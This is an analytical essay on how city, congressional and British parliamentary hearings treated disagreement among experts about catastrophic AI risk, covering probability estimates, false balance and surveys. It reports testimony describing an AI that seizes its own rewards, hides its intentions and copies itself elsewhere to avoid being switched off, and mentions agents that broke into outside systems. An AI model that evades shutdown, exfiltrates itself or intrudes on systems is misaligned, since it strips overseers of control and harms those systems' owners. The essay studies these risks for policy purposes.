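Dwyer took the question to be about probability. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), Dwyer answered "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer then said the commitment to safety was what mattered.

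Bourgon had said almost the same thing in 2023, when he told Miller that any probability he might give was unacceptably high. The answer sounded like a reason for urgency from the head of an institute that warns about AI, but like an evasion from an employee of a company building the technology. Menin's impatience is understandable, because OpenAI kept training models while its representative called a 1 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

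She could have tested one part of the answer. Dwyer said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. If a 1 percent chance is unacceptable, the case must show that the chance is below 1 percent. The obvious follow-up was to ask whether OpenAI had made this case for the models it was then training, and who outside the company had checked it. One of the council's proposals would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and whoever gave the approval would need to know how strong the case had to be.

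There was also a fair reason for having no figure. Engineers can estimate how often a bridge or a pump will fail because they designed it and have records of similar ones. Kokotajlo told the council that AI was "more like psychology than engineering", since companies train their systems instead of designing them. He added that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If such scores don't predict behavior, nobody can calculate the chance of catastrophe from them. Turner's "one in three" is therefore an informed judgment, not a measurement, and the company staff could have offered their own.

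The company staff had reasons not to give a figure. Turner and Coxon spoke for themselves, while the staff spoke for employers that may have had no agreed figure. Answering zero would have been awkward, because Amodei and Altman had said in September that AI development needed to slow down. Any substantial figure would have raised the question of why the companies were carrying on.

If Russell's account is right, industry's answers had changed since 2023, when people with a financial interest put the risk at zero. Nobody is reported to have done so in New York. The answers may have changed because models had become more capable over those three years and because of the recent break-ins. The difference could also come from who was asked, since the 2023 forum included two investors and a robotics executive, while all four people in New York worked for companies that build the most advanced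 models.

Readers can check the New York answers in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which has the full text of the hearing with every speaker's turns and times, but nobody outside the forum can check who said zero. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, an average of under six minutes each.

### Why the numbers did not settle anything

Polling a panel is a good way to find out whether its members disagree. In eight and a half minutes, Schumer learned that some well-informed people saw no chance of catastrophe from AGI and at least one saw a chance of 10 percent or more. A poll also gets answers from guests who would otherwise have talked about something else.

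Asking the whole panel can't reconcile the disagreement because a probability does not contain the reasons for it. Matching answers can mislead as much as different ones. Suppose two witnesses both say 10 percent. One is certain that AGI will arrive this century and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. The other thinks AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving but would certainly be disastrous. A senator who heard only the numbers would think the two agreed, but the first would want Congress to make AGI safer and the second would want Congress to make sure that nobody builds it.

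People who hear a number without the reasons behind it also tend to guess at them. Russell attributed the estimates of zero to money. Omaar recalled a conversation about whether the alarm came from genuine fear or from other motives. Motives are easier to argue about than forecasts because the argument requires no knowledge of AI, but neither side can prove its case.

Finding out why people disagree takes longer, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, where forecasters from the two sides worked together. After the last guest answered, Schumer still had more than fifty minutes of the first hour left, enough time to ask a guest who said zero and one who said double digits whether they disagreed about when AGI would arrive or about whether people could control it.

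## When does a balanced panel mislead?

Schumer's poll of the eighth forum showed senators that the guests disagreed, but not how many experts outside the room held each view. If 95 percent of experts agreed with one camp, senators who heard a few people from each would have come away thinking experts were more evenly divided than they were, even though everyone had spoken honestly. This is false balance: presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one.

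### Balance in climate reporting

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. It compared them with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN-sponsored body that had concluded that people were contributing to the warming. It defined bias as the gap between the coverage and this scientific consensus, so an article could be biased without favoring either side.

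Of the 340 articles that dealt with the cause of warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural fluctuations. Another 35 percent mentioned both but stressed human activity, which was closest to the scientists' position, and 6 percent stressed doubts about the human role. Most of the distortion came from the balanced articles.

In 1988, the year NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about warming, most coverage stressed the human contribution. From 1990, the subject became more political, a small group of skeptics became regular sources, and balanced accounts became the norm.

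Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles about what to do, and 78 percent gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that mandatory action was necessary. The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that they had confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. Scientists can establish whether people are warming the planet, but whether governments should force companies to cut emissions also depends on the costs and who should bear them. Inkstain's earlier post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) said that polls had repeatedly shown the American public accepting the consensus, despite the balanced coverage.

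Committee hearings usually mix forecasting questions with policy questions. How likely AI is to escape human control is a forecasting question, but whether to license AI companies also depends on costs and values. Giving supporters and opponents of licensing equal time can therefore be fair even if experts largely agree about the danger.

### One expert from each side

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how hearing from two opposing experts affects an audience. In one experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

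Two of the statements had strong support. Ninety-three percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. Eighty-six percent agreed with a statement defending higher taxi fares at busy times, and 4 percent disagreed. The other two statements, on automation and the minimum wage, divided the economists.

On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the opposing comments perceived much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The exact percentages were on the same screen as the comments, so readers could have corrected for the effect. On the two issues that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

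Readers were also more willing to base policy on the economists' views when the comment from the economist who agreed came first. Their average willingness was then 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87 otherwise. That may be relevant to a chair deciding who testifies first.

Koehler ran a similar test with film reviews. All participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, and those who saw only these counts scored the critics' agreement at 3.63 on average. The average fell to 2.53 among people who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, but rose to 4.48 among those who also read excerpts from two typical reviews, which were similar to each other.

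These participants were not legislators, who have staff and can ask questions. The experiments also did not cover science or subjects on which people already had strong opinions. A hearing could still have a larger effect than a few written sentences. Koehler thought a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more, and members usually hear witnesses without seeing any count of expert opinion.

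Adding a count or a statement of consensus seems to help, but Koehler's results suggest that a balanced panel can still mislead. In a later experiment described by Northwestern University, readers gave less weight to climate change deniers after seeing a statement that stressed the broader agreement among experts.

### Do experts agree about AI risk?

A panel can give a false impression of balance only if opinion is lopsided. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to find out what computer scientists, economists and other specialists expect from AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped the full range of views. The panel's members answer new questions about once a month and include superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

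The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To qualify, AGI had to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

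The next round asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

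| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A witness who says 2 percent and another who says 10 percent could both be quoting the median expert and differ only over how fast AI will improve by 2030. Medians also hide how widely individual estimates of doom vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they range from effectively zero to 99.9 percent.

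The size of the disaster matters too. The same experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a separate study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These estimates are far above the forecasting panel's figures for 2030, probably because the experts in the 2025 study counted much smaller disasters as catastrophic.

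*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risks, such as human extinction. Malicious use came first at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Tech Brew (2025) cautioned that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

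Views may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because a person can favor this without ranking extinction as their main worry.

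Whether a balanced panel misleads also depends on who counts as an expert. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which was higher because some gave very high figures. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

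Researchers have also argued over the 2023 survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues thought asking for a probability of extinction hid the diversity of opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust its methods were.

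Even a well-run survey can quickly become outdated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the central estimate for when AI will match people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. It also reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts saw an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter saw a 30 percent chance. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

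Experts agree less about the probability of an AI catastrophe than Koehler's economists did about carbon taxes, but they come closer to agreement on some narrower points. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. A hearing that gave equal time to opponents of such research would come closer to false balance than one that gave equal time to two differing forecasts of extinction risk.

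### Four seats in proportion

A committee could try to avoid the problem by choosing witnesses in proportion to expert opinion. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 54 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The remaining 4 percent gave none of these answers. The table shows each view's proportional share of four seats and how often a random panel of four researchers would leave it out.

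| View | Share of researchers | Seats out of four | Chance of being left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 54% | 2.16 | 4% |
| About equal | 33% | 1.32 | 20% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 0.36 | 69% |

The last column is the chance of missing a view with one random pick, raised to the fourth power. For the 9 percent who think the risks are greater, it is 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.69. A committee would need to hear 32 researchers picked at random to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

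A four-person panel can mislead even when the committee deliberately picks witnesses in proportion to researchers' views. Two seats would go to people who see more benefits than risks and one to somebody who thinks the two are equal. The 9 percent of researchers who think the risks are greater have a proportional share of 0.36 of a seat. That is the largest fraction left over, so the fourth seat would go to somebody who shares their view. This group would then have a quarter of the panel, or no seats if the committee left it out.

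The result also depends on the question. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A proportional panel of four would include about two of these researchers, and a random panel of four would include none of them only 6 to 15 percent of the time.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI will probably do more good than harm and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues found that even among researchers who expected more harm than good, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Committee staff who want a proportional panel must first decide which survey question to base it on, and that choice can give worried researchers two seats instead of one.

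### Skeptics given equal standing

Critics have made four different complaints about AI panels: that skeptics got as much standing as people worried about AI risk, that distant dangers overshadowed present harms, that nobody on the panel disagreed, and that people with an interest in the outcome appeared as neutral experts.

The complaint about inviting skeptics most resembles the climate case. Stuart Russell made a version of it about the eighth forum, saying he was surprised that senators had invited people who saw no risk. The surveys give him only limited support, since about half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster below 5 percent. Guests who thought the danger very small were therefore not a fringe.

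None of the congressional hearings described above seated a witness who expected catastrophe beside one who argued that it was very unlikely. The September 2024 hearing came closest, but Margaret Mitchell questioned the concept of human-level AI there without disputing William Saunders's forecast. The hearings usually left out skeptics of catastrophe rather than giving them too much weight.

### Distant dangers and present harms

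Leach objected to promises of future benefits partly because they were speculative and offered no evidence that others could contest. She thought these promises hid present harms, including automated scams, to which older people are especially vulnerable, and pollution that falls most heavily on Black communities.

She draws on political theorist Langdon Winner's account of a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. An estimated 32,000 people lost their jobs in the tomato industry, and an organization representing farmworkers sued university officials. Many people saw the critics as opponents of progress, so the harm to the workers did not get a fair hearing.

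O'Donovan and colleagues make a charge similar to Leach's, but about warnings. They write that the field of AI safety has put existential and speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones that fall unequally on people. Their survey gives this some support, since far more researchers named misuse or misinformation than extinction as their main worry.

The July 2023 hearing fits the complaint best, since all three witnesses warned of extreme dangers and none specialized in discrimination or consumer harm. But the complaint fits the series as a whole less well. Of the 21 witnesses on Leach's list, eight testified at hearings on journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns, compared with three at the July hearing. Senators also asked few questions about catastrophe at the hearings where they could have.

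Her list does show another gap, as none of the witnesses came from a group representing older people or communities near data centers. Spending more time on catastrophic risk did not necessarily cause that gap. Committees could have invited such a witness to the hearing on deepfakes, for instance, where three of the four witnesses came from companies.

The reply to the complaint is that ignoring a contested but grave risk is not neutral. The forecasting panel's median forecast if progress is slow was a 1 percent chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an expected loss of at least 8 million lives. A legislator who leaves the subject out in effect forecasts a chance of zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that knowledgeable people's estimates deserve serious attention even though nobody can know the objective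 probability.

A critic could answer that multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous number can justify almost any agenda. Experts have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, so nobody can check whether their 1 percent should be 0.01 percent. Leach quotes two critics of the industry who say that extraordinary claims about AI require extraordinary evidence.

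This is a fair reason to question a forecast closely, but a committee can do that only if it hears the forecast. At the House hearing of 21 May 2025, for example, members weighed a moratorium on state AI laws without hearing any forecast of catastrophe.

### Panels with no dissenter

Koehler's film experiment suggests why a one-sided panel can mislead. People who read two similar reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the counts. Members who hear five witnesses describe the same danger may likewise conclude that experts in general agree, especially if they have no survey of experts to compare with the testimony.

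At Hawley's hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn told senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. That spring, the median expert on the forecasting panel had not expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability until 2030, and the median superforecaster had said 2028. An expert who held the 2030 view would probably have doubted Hobbhahn's date, so the committee did not hear a credible dissenting view.

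But a dissenter who quoted the spring figures would have faced a good reply. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to handle 3.4-hour tasks at that level of reliability. In early May, before the survey closed, testers at METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Senators would have learned more from this exchange than from either forecast alone.

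Part of Hawley's hearing did not need a dissenter, because models had broken into outside systems and he needed witnesses who could explain how. The case for a dissenter was stronger when the witnesses turned to predictions. The same was true of Cruz's hearing in May 2025, where no one challenged the four executives' shared optimism about AI. Koehler found that opposing comments barely changed how people saw issues on which experts were already divided, so adding an opponent to either panel would probably have carried little risk of false balance.

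### Interested witnesses as neutral experts

In the climate debate, balanced coverage sometimes suited people with money at stake. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which opponents of climate action proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. They would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Because journalists habitually gave both sides, these opponents could benefit without persuading many scientists.

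The four witnesses on Cruz's panel were openly chief executives or presidents of companies, so senators could judge their advice accordingly. Eric Schmidt's interests were less clear when he testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, because he appeared as chair of a policy nonprofit but had run Google. Leach cites an earlier case in which a national commission of Schmidt and other members, including technology executives, recommended public funding for AI research infrastructure while he was its chair. Supporters described this as "democratizing" access to AI research, while she thinks it also served the industry's interests.

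The complaint can also apply to witnesses who warn of danger. A law requiring outside tests of AI models would increase demand for the work of METR and Apollo Research, whose staff testified to Hawley. That does not make their evidence wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake, but a committee that excluded all such people would lose most of those who know how the models behave. A simpler approach would be to ask every witness to disclose private payments, which the House rules do not require, and then ask them all the same factual questions.

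### What an extreme forecast can cost a witness

Legislators also judge forecasts by how extreme they sound. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees supported him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one researcher's estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

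*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, called for prudent policymaking and said that "we need AI to flourish". House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

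One committee's ranking member, a Democrat who spoke anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong. The member said people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility, but accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better.

This reaction has some basis. Even with rapid progress, the forecasting panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2030, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, was 1 percent. A forecast that everyone has a substantial chance of dying by then is well outside the middle of expert opinion. But an extreme prediction can be correct, as the experts who were most confident about AI and mathematics found in November. Since nobody has a track record on AGI, a listener has to examine the reasons for a forecast to know whether to discount it.

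Witnesses may soften what they say if they expect members to react badly to strong views. Suppose two witnesses privately put the chance of catastrophe this century at 40 percent and 2 percent. If the first says only that the risk is "real", to avoid sounding alarmist, and the second says that it is "small but worth watching", members will hear two people who nearly agree, even though the panel is balanced.

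One anonymous comment cannot show how common the ranking member's view was, and the same warnings led other members to act. The member did support a proposal for a select committee on AI, saying it "would be a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject in depth when such a committee could do that.

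## How do British select committees deal with experts who disagree?

A British select committee normally ends an inquiry with a report of its conclusions, so when experts contradict each other, its members have to decide how to treat the disagreement. After a congressional hearing, the committee can just print the transcript. Two British committees, one in the House of Commons and one in the House of Lords, had to make this decision about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and only the Lords committee gave a timescale for the danger.

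### From open call to agreed report

Select committee members come from different parties and "aim to work together and reach agreement", according to UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee*. In the Commons, each government department has a committee of up to 11 members that examines its work. Lords committees cover broader subjects.

According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, an inquiry usually starts with published terms of reference and often a public call for written evidence. *Select committees currently accepting written evidence* (2025), a guide for academics from Research and Innovation Portsmouth, says the committee will read and publish every submission and may invite the author to speak. Experts the staff had not thought of can therefore put a forecast on the record if they hear about the inquiry and have time to write.

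Small panels of witnesses appear one after another, usually in public. Members tend to divide the questions by theme instead of taking timed turns by party, so one member can follow up several times before the chair moves on. UK Parliament's *Select committee inquiries* says that members generally agree on the report's text by consensus but sometimes vote, and that departments should respond to their committees within 60 days.

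The government took longer to reply on AI. According to the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, it answered the Commons committee's interim report after 77 days, the Lords after 90, and the Commons committee's final report after 227, though a general election came between the final report and the reply.

### An hour on human extinction

The Commons inquiry began in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first witnesses, on 25 January 2023, were two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, who together had about an hour. Members had no five-minute limit, so they could question witnesses at length. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records ten numbered questions each from Tracey Crouch and Aaron Bell, both Conservatives.

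When Crouch asked about the risks of AI systems, Cohen said superhuman AI carried a different kind of risk, in that "it could kill everyone". He compared training an AI with training an animal. A dog that gets treats for good behavior will learn to behave well, unless it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably just take the bag of treats. Developers also train AI by rewarding it, so he argued that a system that could seize control of its own rewards would have a reason to do so. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

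Cohen thought systems that only make predictions, or that imitate people, would not behave this way. He wanted regulators to prohibit a narrow class of algorithms that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, a ban that would leave most of the economic value of AI untouched.

Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen answered that a devious system would avoid raising suspicion and would first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and moved on to ask whether an AI's results were repeatable. Bell compared the fear with the worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe, much as Hodan Omaar would in Washington that December. Cohen replied that physicists had looked closely at the CERN worry and dismissed it, whereas researchers who looked closely at AI still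 found cause for concern.

Osborne also thought the "bleak scenario" was realistic. AI, he said, was an attempt to capture what had let humans transform the planet, and humans had wiped out the dodo. But he said current systems were very far from human intelligence, and that ChatGPT, for example, could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster.

Bell then asked where AI would be in five, ten and twenty years. Osborne was confident that for at least five years AI would not rival people at leadership, negotiation or persuasion, and said his predictions after that became "much murkier". Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take another sixty. Both witnesses gave dates, but only Cohen indicated a probability, with the word "small".

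The MPs challenged the forecasts more persistently than the senators did in the hearings described above. But no expert on the panel disagreed with Cohen, so the objections came from people who knew much less about AI than he did. Immediately after the Oxford researchers, the committee heard from Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK and Manish Patel, who ran a healthcare AI company. Nobody asked either of them whether Cohen was right. Metcalfe told them he did not necessarily believe in the "dystopian future" and asked what governments should do to prevent it. Holden recommended giving existing regulators more capacity and coordination, and Patel wanted stricter rules for AI that approached human intelligence.

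Members did press Holden on a different forecast, that AI could add 10 percent to the British economy by the end of 2030. Bell pointed out that this meant an extra 1 percent of growth a year, and Greg Clark, the chair, asked Holden to send the committee the source in writing.

### The twelfth challenge

The committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its findings in *The governance of artificial intelligence* in August 2023. It had received more than 100 written submissions and heard from 24 people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, sent a submission on extreme risks, which it describes in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*.

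The MPs listed twelve challenges for anyone governing AI, starting with bias and ending with "the Existential challenge". On the last, they wrote that "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and added that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security".

This wording let MPs sign the same report whether or not they took Cohen seriously. It acknowledges the disagreement without saying who holds which view, how likely the threat is or when it might arrive. The proposed remedy also fits some dangers better than others, because national security agencies are used to dealing with terrorists and hostile states, whereas Cohen feared a system that nobody had meant to be hostile.

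Elsewhere the committee did take a side. It wrote that people should not see AI as magic or as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". This was a reasonable description of ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, but it came close to ruling out the kind of machine Cohen had warned about. His argument did not require sentience, only a system that was very good at getting its reward.

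In May 2024 the committee published its final report before the general election. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the report's main message was that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate. A new committee published the government's reply in January 2025.

### Two professors and one question

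In July 2023, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee started its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It asked what needed to happen over the next one to three years. At the first session, the chair, Baroness Stowell, said she wanted to look at "the here and now" (transcript from UK Parliament).

In its call for evidence, the committee acknowledged that forecasts were uncertain and asked how to improve confidence in them. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) recommended a government-funded center for evaluating AI, because better tests would give a better idea of where the technology was going.

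Contributors disagreed throughout the inquiry about whether language models pose an existential risk. In written evidence, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that the models' current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those such a risk would require. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting "speculative claims of AI risk" protect large companies from competition.

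The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard the oral evidence on 19 September 2023 and published the transcript as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The panel had four witnesses: Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate two months earlier; Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models; and representatives of a security company and a company that fights disinformation. Stowell put the question to the two professors and asked for a simple answer.

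Blunsom said he did not see a strong existential risk from language models, at least not one that called for a national response like the responses to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He acknowledged that other experts would assess the technology's risk differently.

Russell then replied to Blunsom directly, whereas witnesses in the Senate hearings rarely replied to one another. He said he "would not completely disagree" about the models as they existed. He did not think they were on the direct path to superintelligence, but he called them a piece of the puzzle. The biggest missing piece, he said, was long-term planning in the real world, and many groups were making rapid progress on it. Some of his distinguished colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to decide what to do. He was more conservative but could not be certain that it would take more than twenty.

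Stowell asked Russell to explain the missing piece. Russell said that AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot has to send its motors a command every thousandth of a second, so looking 70 steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. For example, they first decide to attend a committee meeting and later work out which foot to move. An AI that could plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

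Within a few minutes, the Lords committee had learned that Russell and Blunsom both thought current models were limited, and that the danger depended on how soon someone solved planning. This partly reconciled their views, and went further than Blumenthal's hearings did on AGI. But nobody asked Blunsom how long he thought solving planning would take. Lord Griffiths told Russell that his answer had "frightened the life out of me", and the next questioner, Baroness Harding, brought the panel back to risks expected within three years.

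### What the Lords concluded

The table compares the judgements in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) with those of the Commons committee.

| Committee | Danger | Period | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, August 2023 | A major threat to human life | None stated | "if that is a possibility" |
| Lords, February 2024 | Catastrophic: more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage | Three years | "not likely", but "cannot be ruled out" |
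| Lords, February 2024 | Existential: a global threat to human life | Three years | "almost certain" not to happen |
| Lords, February 2024 | Existential | Ten years | "highly likely" not to happen |
| Lords, February 2024 | Existential | None stated | "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" |

These judgements are much more useful than most of what Congress heard because they define the outcome and give a time period. The committee took its definition of a catastrophe from the government's National Risk Register, which ranks dangers by deaths and cost. That definition includes much smaller disasters than the one used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which requires the death of a tenth of humanity.

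The phrases are still vague. They resemble the scale British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "remote chance" means at most about 5 percent. On that scale, the peers were allowing a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster within a decade, which would be very alarming and would contradict their own "remote chance". They almost certainly meant a much smaller number.

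The committee argued that no system capable of posing an existential risk yet existed, that language models could not plan, and that experts disagreed about the long-term likelihood. It also cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. If such AI had, say, a one in ten chance of causing an existential disaster, the risk by 2035 would be 1 percent. The ten-year judgement is therefore compatible with those surveys, but the committee did not show any calculation.

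In its summary, the committee went further than in the chapter itself, calling concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". In the chapter, it hoped that such concern would decline and said the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities. Russell had not forecast a disaster within ten years, so showing that one was unlikely in that period did not show that he was exaggerating. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), an article for technology lawyers, opened with the broader complaint that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.

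### Who won the argument

The committee accepted Blunsom's position on the forecast, which the Oxford Internet Institute also supported. It still recorded the dissenting view in the next paragraph. There it quoted Russell by name, including his remark about twenty years, and added that the timing remained "a matter of debate and concern" for some experts.

The committee's omissions made the dissent look weaker. It did not mention the colleagues who thought there might be only five years, the only statement by either professor that directly challenged its ten-year judgement. It quoted Blunsom's doubt about "a strong existential risk" without his comparison to nuclear proliferation and climate change, which made a remark about priorities read as a flatter denial. Readers can check both omissions only because the committee published the transcript.

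The committee was more receptive to Russell's views on policy. He had told the peers that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them when they should be building safe systems, and he wanted regulators to be able to recall a dangerous one. The committee recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute encourage systems that were "safe by design". It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and powers to suspend releases and order recalls. It thought relying on companies' voluntary commitments would be naive.

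So the committee could doubt Russell's most serious warning and still adopt much of his advice, since nearer dangers justified it too. The Lords' position here matched what David Evan Harris would tell Blumenthal that September, that people with different fears often want the same rules.

### Capture, and who was in the room

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and recognized that organizations might have an interest in emphasizing or downplaying danger. It examined the position of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government had chosen to lead its work on AI safety, and found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy. It still asked for more openness, including a public statement within six months that people in such posts had dealt with their conflicts of interest.

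The Lords also declared their own interests. Lord Kamall, for example, sat unpaid on the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, which submitted evidence. The committee's specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, was a director at the Alan Turing Institute, which sent two witnesses. He agreed to avoid policy work on the inquiry's core topics until it ended.

Of the 41 people who gave oral evidence, about 14 (34 percent) worked for or invested in companies that build or sell AI, counting BT and Mozilla.ai. Adding the security firm NCC Group and techUK brings the total to 16 (39 percent), close to industry's share in the American hearings and forums of 2023 and 2024. Company witnesses were a minority in the inquiry as a whole, but they were two of the four named sources that the section on existential risk relies on. Those two, Owen Larter of Microsoft and Blunsom,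 expected AI safety to mature in the coming years. The Oxford Internet Institute was also reassuring, and only Russell took the opposite view.

An open call for evidence did not fix this. The committee received more than 900 pages of written evidence, much of it from publishers, authors and musicians concerned about copyright. The list of contributors does not include the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or Anthropic, whose chief executive had warned the US Senate about biological attacks that July. They may have been busy or thought an inquiry into the next three years was not relevant to them. The committee's staff partly made up for their absence by citing published work, including a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks.

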